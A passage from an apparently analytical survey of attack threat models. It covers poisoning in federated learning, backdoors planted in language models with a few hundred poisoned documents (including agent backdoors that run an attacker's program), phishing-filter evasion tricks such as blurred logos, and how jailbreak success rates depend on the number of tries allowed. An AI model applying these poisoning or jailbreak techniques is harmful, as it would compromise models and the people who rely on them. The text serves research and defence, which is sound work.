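The number of devices per round matters too. The simulations picked 25 or 50, while real systems pick up to 5,000. With 0.01% of devices compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

- 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% with 50 devices per round
- 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39% with 5,000 devices per round

In a training run of 500 rounds, if the server picks 50 devices per round, the attacker waits 200 rounds on average before a compromised device is picked. If the server picks 5,000, the wait is two or three rounds, so the attacker would probably ruin the model before it had learned much. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the many rounds that include no compromised device. They acknowledge that picking more devices makes model poisoning more effective against plain averaging, but they don't qualify their conclusion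 that it is robust.

The verdict is much better supported for servers with a defense. With norm-bounding or either of two more elaborate methods, the realistic attackers reduced accuracy by no more than 1 point on any task. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with model poisoning on 0.1% of devices, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two methods. Norm-bounding needs hardly more computation than averaging, so the practical advice to use a defense that needs little computation is sound. But according to the same paper, plain averaging was the only method that applications used.

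Two of the paper's four authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, which runs federated learning on people's phones and benefits from a finding that it is safe. They also knew such systems better than most academics. Anyone can repeat the simulations, since the datasets are public. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are harder to check because they come from surveys and expert discussions, including a Google workshop.

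These limits also fit a giant app better than a small one. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply them to any system with between a thousand and ten billion devices. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. For an app with 1,000 users, it is a tenth of a phone, but an attacker could buy 100 phones for $2,500 and control about 9% of the resulting 1,100 devices. In the simulations, attacks at around 10% reduced accuracy, even against some of the defenses. The CIFAR-10 simulation had only 1,000 devices by default, so its 0.01% can't be a literal count of devices.

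### Backdoors under practical conditions

An untargeted attacker has to corrupt the model's outputs on almost all inputs, whereas a backdoor attacker only has to change them on inputs that contain the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabeling can plant a backdoor even when it has no effect on general accuracy. Their results therefore don't show that federated learning resists backdoors.

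In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran six published backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. They simulated 100 devices, and the server picked ten at random in each round. The attacker controlled 1% to 10% of the devices, had no access to honest devices' updates, and didn't scale up the poisoned updates. Chen and colleagues averaged attack success over the last tenth of training because a backdoor can work in one round and fail in the next.

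Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but results varied much more under practical conditions. On hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others did poorly at every attacker share. On shopping records, the DBA attack reached a high success rate at one attacker share, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles.

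Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimate the risk, partly because they give the attacker too many devices and let those devices take part in every round. But their comparison doesn't isolate either cause. According to the paper's appendix, the ideal and practical settings differ in how much the devices vary in their data, speed and connections, while the attacker's share covers the same range in both. The experiment therefore shows mainly that variation among devices makes many backdoors less reliable.

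The two papers also call very different attackers "practical". Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a 1% share as impractically high, while Chen and colleagues use it as their minimum. On Gboard, 1% to 10% would be 10 million to 100 million phones.

Chen and colleagues list nine industry platforms and simulators, seven of which have no stated protection against poisoning. Results for undefended averaging are therefore relevant to real products, although a company may add its own defense to a platform that lacks one.

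### Two probability examples, recomputed

Chen and colleagues use two calculations to show how unrealistic earlier assumptions were. In one, an attacker who wants a 99% chance that at least four of the ten devices picked in a round are compromised must control at least 71 of the 100 devices. That figure is correct if the server can pick the same device twice in a round. If it picks ten different devices, as it normally would, the attacker needs 69.

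The correction hardly matters, and the example is a fair criticism of papers that assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 devices would have four or more of them in a round only about 0.8% of the time, or roughly four times in 500 rounds.

The other example is an attack that lasts five rounds in a row. The server picks 10% of the devices each round, so Chen and colleagues put the chance of such an attack at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it "almost impossible". But this is the chance that the server picks one particular device in five particular rounds. An attacker with several devices can use a different one each round.

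With ten compromised devices out of 100, the chance that a round includes at least one is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67%

and the chance that this happens five times in a row is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. That is more than 13,000 times the published figure, for an attacker whom Chen and colleagues themselves treat as practical. The attacker also doesn't need five particular rounds. Over 500 rounds, a run of five with at least one compromised device in each is practically certain. The published figure is right only for an attacker who has a single device and a single chance.

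### 250 documents

Federated learning papers gave attackers too many devices, whereas research on language models underestimated attackers by assuming that they had to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow, until the attack becomes impractical.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers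 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random and ran each combination three times.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

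With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. An average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the older assumption of 0.1%:

| Model size | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
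| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the larger model, the percentage assumption would have made the attacker's work look about 600 times greater than it was. One person can write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 would take an organized effort or a lot of automation.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Using a hundred times more clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. According to the curve they fitted to the results, the number needed for an 80% success rate rises from about 30 to about 34. They warn that other curves would also fit, so these figures illustrate how weak the effect is and shouldn't serve as a forecast.

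The number depends on how the model is trained, though. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. The order of the data also mattered, because poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning had little effect by the end, after enough clean data.

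### What the experiment leaves open

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior that does limited harm. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They leave open whether more complex behavior needs more documents, and they didn't train any model larger than 13 billion parameters.

Before releasing a model, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tested a simplified version of this training on another backdoor, which made models switch from English to German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English greatly weakened the backdoor. In an open model called Pythia, similar training almost removed it. The test favored the defender because the examples directly opposed the hidden behavior, whereas a real developer wouldn't know which behavior to train against.

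The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. If a developer's filters remove 90% of them, the attacker has to publish 2,500 to have 250 left, which is still far fewer than 155,000.

### Later experiments

Several later studies support measuring fine-tuning attacks by the number of poisoned examples, although the thresholds differ. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors through adapters, which are small add-ons to a model. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but no more than 15 in one with 7 billion.

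*SilentCall* (2026) tried to make an AI agent use a software tool in a hidden way, which took many more examples. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The proportion still mattered, because without enough harmless data the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which made the attack easy to detect. The attacker therefore needed enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to work, but no more than the number of harmless ones.

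*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up on training from scratch. The researchers poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using clean data for all the later training. The backdoor, which made the agent download and run an attacker's program, survived the later training. This result answers part of the question Souly and colleagues had left open.

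The attack also required far more poisoned text. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The trigger in that test was a file path containing a company's name. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. When the researchers kept the rare string but cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the figure fell to 1.4%, based on a single training run.

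Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. Similar amounts of poisoned text had very different effects depending on the behavior, the trigger and the later training, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to backdoors in general. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results can't show whether the number of documents or their share of the text matters more for this attack. Larger models were more vulnerable, with success for the file-path trigger rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as model size increased.

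### When a percentage is the wrong unit

An attacker pays for phones or writes documents, so the percentage of devices or data they control indicates their budget only if the size of the system is also known. A hundred phones are about 10% of a system with 1,000 devices and 0.00001% of one with a billion. The percentage may still help predict the damage, depending on how the system combines what it receives.

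Norm-bounding limits each device's influence on the average, so honest devices dilute the attacker's contribution. The percentage of devices the attacker controls is then a reasonable guide to the damage, and a fixed number of attacker-controlled phones becomes less dangerous as the system grows. A percentage also makes sense for general damage to a language model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses the share of corrupted tokens to model how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text.

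Under plain averaging, one enlarged update can be enough to poison the model, so the risk depends mainly on how often the server picks a compromised device. If an attacker controls 100 of a billion phones and the server picks 5,000 per round, it will pick one of the attacker's phones about once in 2,000 rounds. Even that share, 0.00001%, could ruin a long training run on an undefended server.

For a backdoor in a language model, the percentage of training data that is poisoned can be misleading even as a guide to the damage. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, which is probably why adding more of it barely weakens the backdoor. A paper that tests 0.1% on a small model and keeps that percentage for a large one assumes more poisoned examples as the training set grows. If the attack then looks impractical, the reason may be the fixed percentage rather than any greater resistance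 in the larger model.

Counting compromised devices can also miss an attack. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) spread poisoned data across honest devices in a federated system, so none of the devices were malicious. With less than 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defenses designed to find malicious devices failed to catch it.

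## What attackers of phishing and spam filters know, do and spend

People who run phishing and spam filters can watch attackers at work, which few researchers get to do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared what these operators see with what research papers assume. Four of the six researchers worked in industry, at Meta and two security companies. The team found attackers blurring logos and misspelling words, while most of the papers they read dealt with neural networks for images. The study could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks, though, so its evidence doesn't fully support its title.

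### A month of suspected phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a real website, such as a bank's, to get people to type in their passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector that examines screenshots with several image classifiers, which check for things like logos and login forms. The detector scores each page and blocks or allows it based on the score. Human analysts review pages with inconclusive scores.

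In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers considered only the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, which left 9,174 uncertain cases. Two researchers inspected screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The other 4,500 had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data.

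These were the most common tricks on the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Including the rarer tricks, the counts total 147, so some pages combined several. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture. None of them requires access to the detector. To get feedback, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted.

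The researchers found no sign of gradient-based attacks, but this is weak evidence that nobody uses them. A fully successful attack makes the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless, so the page never reaches an analyst and could not have been in the sample. Small pixel changes are also hard to spot in a screenshot. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such attacks and could only be certain by asking the attacker. They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six, but people can report only the attacks they notice.

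The study gives better evidence that simple tricks still cause problems for a modern detector. In an experiment by Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), easy, realistic changes to phishing pages similarly made detectors 3% to 10% worse, although some detectors were immune to the most realistic changes.

### Four layers at Facebook

Papers on spam filters usually imagine a single classifier that reads a post, blocks or allows it, and lets the attacker see the decision immediately. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer has to get past four layers:

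- **Automation:** Facebook looks for bots and scripts. This also stops attackers from sending the system many queries in a short time.
- **Access:** It checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
- **Activity:** It looks for unusual behavior, such as posting much faster than ordinary users do.
- **Application:** Classifiers examine the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech. Research papers typically attack this layer.

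Spammers usually can't tell which layer of defense blocked them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait and see, and it may respond differently to the same post the next time.

If each of the four layers independently let through 10% of spam, only 0.01% would get past all of them. A spammer who fooled the content classifier every time would raise this to 0.1%, so the attack would still fail 99.9% of the time against the whole system. The real layers aren't independent, because they share information, and the paper gives no figures for how much spam each one stops.

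The example also applies only to spammers. A single spam post earns almost nothing, so spammers have to post in bulk, which the first three layers are good at detecting. Someone who uploads one compromising photograph from an ordinary account may get past all three, which makes the robustness of the content classifier much more important.

Spammers who use simple methods can still have money and skill. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, who worked at Facebook, describes well-funded attackers with skilled full-time workers, hacked accounts and global networks of hijacked computers. These resources help attackers get past checks on automation and access, which a better attack on the content classifier would not defeat.

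### What a query count leaves out

Researchers often measure an attack's cost by the number of queries it needs. A 2021 contest shows how misleading that can be. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite their code so that seven detectors each put the probability of phishing below 10%, while the pages still looked the same in a browser. They saw the exact probabilities, which real phishers rarely do. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they had used:

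| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

Checking all ten pages against all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full checks. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, while the third-place contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, all three relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners had considered copying the detectors by sending them large numbers of queries, but decided against it when they saw how few the leading team had used. The fourth team probably automated its attack, which would have saved human effort.

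Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts don't reflect the time and expertise an attack takes. Their claim that the winners took eight times as long as the third-place contestant is less convincing. The winners were two people working for 42 days, which makes 84 person-days, or seven times the other contestant's 12. They also made their first submission on day 31 and said they had waited to see how others did, so how long they actually worked is unknown.

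The conclusion is sound. If each query cost one cent, the winners would have paid $3.20 and the fourth team $99.82. The difference would buy an hour or two of a specialist's time. An attacker who has to pay for both queries and specialist time would probably prefer the method that uses more queries, unless making thousands of them would get the attacker caught.

A malware contest the year before also rewarded knowledge of the field. Contestants had to disguise 50 malicious programs so that they got past machine learning detectors but still worked. The best detector stopped 77% of the disguised programs submitted, but that is an average over attackers of varying skill. The winning attackers got all of theirs past every detector, including this one, mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

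### What the papers assume

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defenses against them, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Commercial filters often use simpler methods as well. Of the 88 papers, 63% ran tests on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusions. About 20% tested a system in real use, but none of those systems was like Facebook's, whose workings and decisions are hidden from users.

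Only three papers stated a cost in money. One priced the projectors needed to fool a camera with light, and the cheapest cost a few hundred dollars. The other two were about model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it and recording the answers. Both estimated that the queries would cost a few dollars. No paper counted the attacker's working time, which may well have been the largest expense in the phishing contest.

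Papers label attacker knowledge inconsistently. An attacker who knows everything about a model except its training data is called "white-box" in one paper and "gray-box" in another. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found similar differences among papers on black-box attacks against image classifiers, so counts of "white-box" and "black-box" papers can only be approximate.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) made the broadest count in *FRAME*, a system for estimating the risk of attacks on machine learning. They used ChatGPT to extract details of attacks from papers published since 2010. White-box attacks made up 52% of the records overall and about 55% in computer vision and speech. Black-box attacks were more common elsewhere, at about 55% in language processing and cybersecurity and up to 60% in computer networks. Researchers in security fields therefore assume somewhat less knowledge,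 but the difference is small given how rarely outsiders can inspect a working filter.

These figures count attacks, so a paper that tests white-box and black-box versions in two fields contributes four records. When the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8, so a gap of a few percentage points between fields could easily be an error.

### What practitioners let outsiders do

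Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI to find out how much access attackers could get in practice (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They compared the answers with the access required for the six most studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, altered inputs, model stealing, and two privacy attacks, one that reveals whether a record was in the training data and one that reveals general properties of that data.

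Every attack was possible against some of the systems. But only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both have the model and control its inputs, which a white-box attack with altered inputs requires. More respondents, 34.6%, let outsiders control the inputs, whether or not they also shared the model. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but didn't show them the result, much like the situation spammers face at Facebook.

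Research on poisoning also tended to assume that attackers could alter more data than they usually can. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Among respondents, 30.3% used no data from public sources and another 20.4% took less than 10% of their data from such sources. An attacker will seldom control all the public data a company uses, so the share they can alter is usually smaller than the share that is public.

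For limits on queries, the survey and the papers compare as follows. The paper columns show how many queries the attacks needed:

| Number of queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Papers on black-box altered inputs | Papers on model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
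| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues consider the papers too generous, because few respondents chose as their limit the number of queries that most of the attacks need. But a system with no limit is open to all of these attacks. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would work within the limits of about 24% of respondents, and one that needs 100 within those of about 29%. Needing a tenth as many queries therefore adds only five percentage points, but getting well below 100 could bring the share up to 44%.

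Even an attack that stays within the limit may do worse than its paper suggests. Recent studies had reported success rates above 95%, but black-box attacks were less effective when Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, ran them on commercial cloud services instead of laboratory models. Wu attributed the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier tests.

In other respects, researchers assumed that attackers had less access than they can have in practice. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models made by others, so an attacker could plant a backdoor without touching the company's own data. Only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied this case. Keeping a dataset private also offers limited protection if its contents come from the internet. Among respondents who said that outsiders couldn't access their training data, at least 42%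 took 1% or more of it from public sources. For a language model, even a much smaller share could contain the few hundred documents needed for a simple backdoor.

The survey counts systems rather than users, so a popular service with unlimited queries counts the same as an internal tool with ten users. Respondents could describe only the access they knew about, so the figures don't include access an attacker gets from an employee who leaks the model's weights. The researchers collected the answers in mid-2023 and left out people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to how companies use language models today.

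### When a robust model isn't worth the money

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs. A company would judge how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's costs with the attacker's gains, and would pay for a defense only if the expected savings exceed the price.

Suppose a gradient-based attack on a filter would do $500,000 of damage in any year when it happened. A more robust model would prevent half of this damage but cost $50,000 a year, including the cost of its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. The model pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is above 20% a year. If attackers already get phishing pages past the filter every week by blurring logos, the company will probably get more for its $50,000 by working on stopping those pages.

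Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument on Twitter in July 2022. Many common attacks already got past detectors, so Berlin saw little reason to prioritize a rarer kind. Berlin also thought that calculating the altered input took far fewer resources than building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognizable mark on them. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

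Battista Biggio, who has studied these attacks for years, replied that the work still made things harder for attackers and showed that models weren't learning what people expected. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos worries about attacks on thousands of customers, while in many papers the attacker wants to get a few malicious files through unnoticed. Blocking an attack within hours does little for the victim if the attacker needed to succeed only once.

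The calculation also depends on whose losses count. In an example from the same paper, malware gets past a detector and the customer pays a ransom. The detector's seller loses very little because the contract usually protects it. The seller can therefore sensibly decide not to improve the model, even though that is bad for the customer.

### Why the calculation may be wrong

A company needs to know how likely an attack is, but successful attacks may leave no trace. It could check a random sample of the pages its detector confidently allowed. If reviewers who could recognize an attack checked 1,000 of these pages and found no attacks, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of allowed pages were attacks. With 300,000 allowed pages a month, there could still be as many as 900 attacks.

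Later papers have added little direct evidence about what attackers do. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that nobody had concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. It cited earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it doesn't show that anyone had looked again. It also argued that most defenses against such attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field, because outsiders can't see or query the model.

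Whether attackers compute gradients may matter less than the debate suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one at each step. This would probably take more attempts than using gradients. But when a gradient-based test finds a damaging input, an attacker may be able to find a similar one by guessing if the system allows enough attempts and gives some feedback.

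Attackers also don't need to understand a method once someone has turned it into a tool. Researchers presented HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's final decision, at a security conference in 2020. The security company Dreadnode now lists it in its documentation among a dozen or so ready-made attacks that users can run against a model. Such tools help companies test their own products, but they also let people attack models with much less expertise.

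AI reduces that cost further. AI agents have already broken some published image defenses for a few dollars each, although they could read the defenses' code, and a phisher can't read a commercial filter's. Berlin's argument seems especially vulnerable to this change because it relied on the expense of building a tool that produces varied attacks. Building one is mostly programming, which AI agents can now do. A spammer with cheaper programming still needs convincing accounts and still doesn't know why a post disappeared, so Facebook's first three layers should lose less of their value than a filter that was safe mainly because attacking it took an expert several days.

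## Jailbreak success rates and the number of attempts allowed

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can ask again, and so can a researcher testing jailbreaks. Published success rates therefore depend on how many tries the researchers allowed, yet one widely cited comparison gave one method 392 tries per request and the other a single try. The rates also depend on which requests the researchers chose and how they decided whether an answer was harmful.

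### A problem without limits

Jailbreak researchers have no equivalent of the pixel limit, because any text might produce a harmful answer. They also have no formal definition of "harmful". Rando and colleagues note that even people find harmfulness hard to judge, because only an expert can tell whether dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, a judge may record a success even though the user has learned nothing.

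Without a formula for harm, a program can't search for the worst input as directly as it can with images. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found better attacks by hand than programs did. That evidence is becoming outdated because AI agents have since designed stronger search programs. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different model.

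Rando and colleagues conclude that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress, and warn that another decade of it may achieve little. One of the four objections they discuss is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, so the results were bound to look worse. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classifiers, because some answers are unacceptable in any context. Rando and colleagues respond to the second objection that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

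The other two objections concern products. The first is that companies can surround a model with filters and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but say it also keeps outsiders from testing the system properly. The second is that newer models seem harder to jailbreak than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones.

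That concession makes "not making any progress" too strong. If typical attackers succeed less often, the risk has fallen, even if an expert still gets through every time. The claim is more convincing for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because a single success may be enough.

They advise separating two kinds of research. A paper about real products can demonstrate an attack without defining harm precisely, as long as the danger is clear. A paper meant to advance the science should study a narrow, well-defined problem, as image researchers did with small pixel changes.

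### Proposed limits

Several teams have tried to define such a problem by limiting the attacker. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) allowed only text that looks reasonably natural. They counted how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in about a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and used those counts to reject any input with an eight-token stretch that was too unusual. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

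They then ran five attacks on ten models, using 300 harmful requests. Without the filter, the best attack succeeded 89% of the time on average. The filter stopped almost all of that attack's inputs, but a version designed to get past the filter still succeeded 82% of the time. A stricter filter worked better, though it would also have rejected 5% of ordinary text. With it, the same attack's success rate rarely exceeded 25% on Llama 2 7B, an older open model.

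Unlike the pixel limit, this rule is one a company can enforce, but it would be unfair to many users. At the 99.9% setting, the filter rejected 0.3% of the test requests in English, 29% in German and 68.7% in Finnish.

Another proposal limits the attacker's computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, note that a model that complies immediately and one that complies on the tenth attempt both have a 100% attack success rate when ten attempts are allowed. They would instead report how many arithmetic operations an attack needs, on average, to succeed on half of the requests. In their tests, the simplest attack succeeded on 99% of requests against a model with 0.5 billion parameters and on 94% against one with 7 billion. Reaching 50% took 8.2 trillion operations on the smaller model and 22.8 trillion on the larger one.

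The success rates don't show this difference, but the operation counts are hard to interpret. They include the operations needed to run the target model, so a larger model can look more secure merely because it takes more computing to run. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot doesn't pay for that computing directly.

The two teams also disagree about the value of making attacks require more resources. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model itself to measure how unusual a text is. The best attack succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much computing against the second. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computing gives a false sense of security, whereas Ehghaghi and colleagues consider it a proper goal for defenders to increase the resources an attacker needs. On a chip that performs 100 trillion operations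 per second, the median attack would take about 9 minutes against the first filter and 39 minutes against the second. The longer time would hardly deter someone who wants one answer, though it might matter to someone who wants thousands.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a reusable jailbreak, one that works on a set share of the requests in a given area. The estimate depends on the attacker's method as well as the model. The leaderboard treats attackers who screen candidate jailbreaks with a few quick tests separately from those who test each candidate in full.

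He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, prefer to count calls to the target model. Every black-box attack has to make them, and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders don't know how much computing a closed model uses. Each call also gives the company running the model another chance to notice the attacker, which limits attempts in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

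Even with equal numbers of calls, the choice of number can decide which attack looks better. He and colleagues compared two methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful requests. TAP uses a second AI model to improve its attempts, while Best-of-N relies on large numbers of random variations:

| Calls allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

A company should therefore worry more about an attacker with one account and a few tries if that attacker uses TAP, at least on this model. Counting only calls to the target leaves out the other resources an attacker uses. The method that needed the fewest such calls, 3.9 on average across five models, also made many calls to the attacker's own model.

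### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a general account of when two success rates can be compared. For them, a threat model for jailbreaks has three parts:

- a success criterion, which determines exactly which answers count as harmful;
- a distribution of goals, meaning the range of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent;
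- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, information and resources.

Researchers can't apply the success criterion or the distribution of requests directly, so they use a judge for the first and a list of requests for the second. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if they are meant to measure comparable things and the judge and the list measure them accurately. Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, even if they had counted the patients carefully.

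Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison between methods allowed different numbers of attempts in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. That paper reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective. The new method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model selects words. It drew eight answers with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request, while GCG got one. A program then selected the most promising of the 392 answers for judging.

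A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The 89% therefore doesn't show whether the new method was better than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which GCG would also get 392 tries, using the different versions of its input that it produces while running. Both methods would then get the same number of answers, but they would still differ in computation and access, because GCG spent 500 rounds of computation on each request and needs the model's weights.

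They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, as the 2023 paper had claimed. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate for a single try stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, the settings that make the model's choice of words most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature.

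The two results are compatible because an average hides differences between requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A request whose chance rises from 0% to 5% adds little to the single-try average, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

### Repeating the plain request

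Many jailbreak papers include a baseline, which is how often the harmful requests succeed without any jailbreak. A study by Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 tries per request and the baseline only one. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the study, the baseline was 31% and the best jailbreak reached 88%, give or take 4 points.

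Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, sending the same 160 requests, unaltered, to the same model at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak's apparent advantage shrank from 57 percentage points to 5. Most of the other methods had scored below 60%, which is lower than this baseline.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing the 83% directly with the 88%, because they used a different judge. They expected the two judges to agree on most answers, but later evidence makes this doubtful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, and tried three judges:

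| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword list, which accepts any answer without a known refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier from the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing | 50% |

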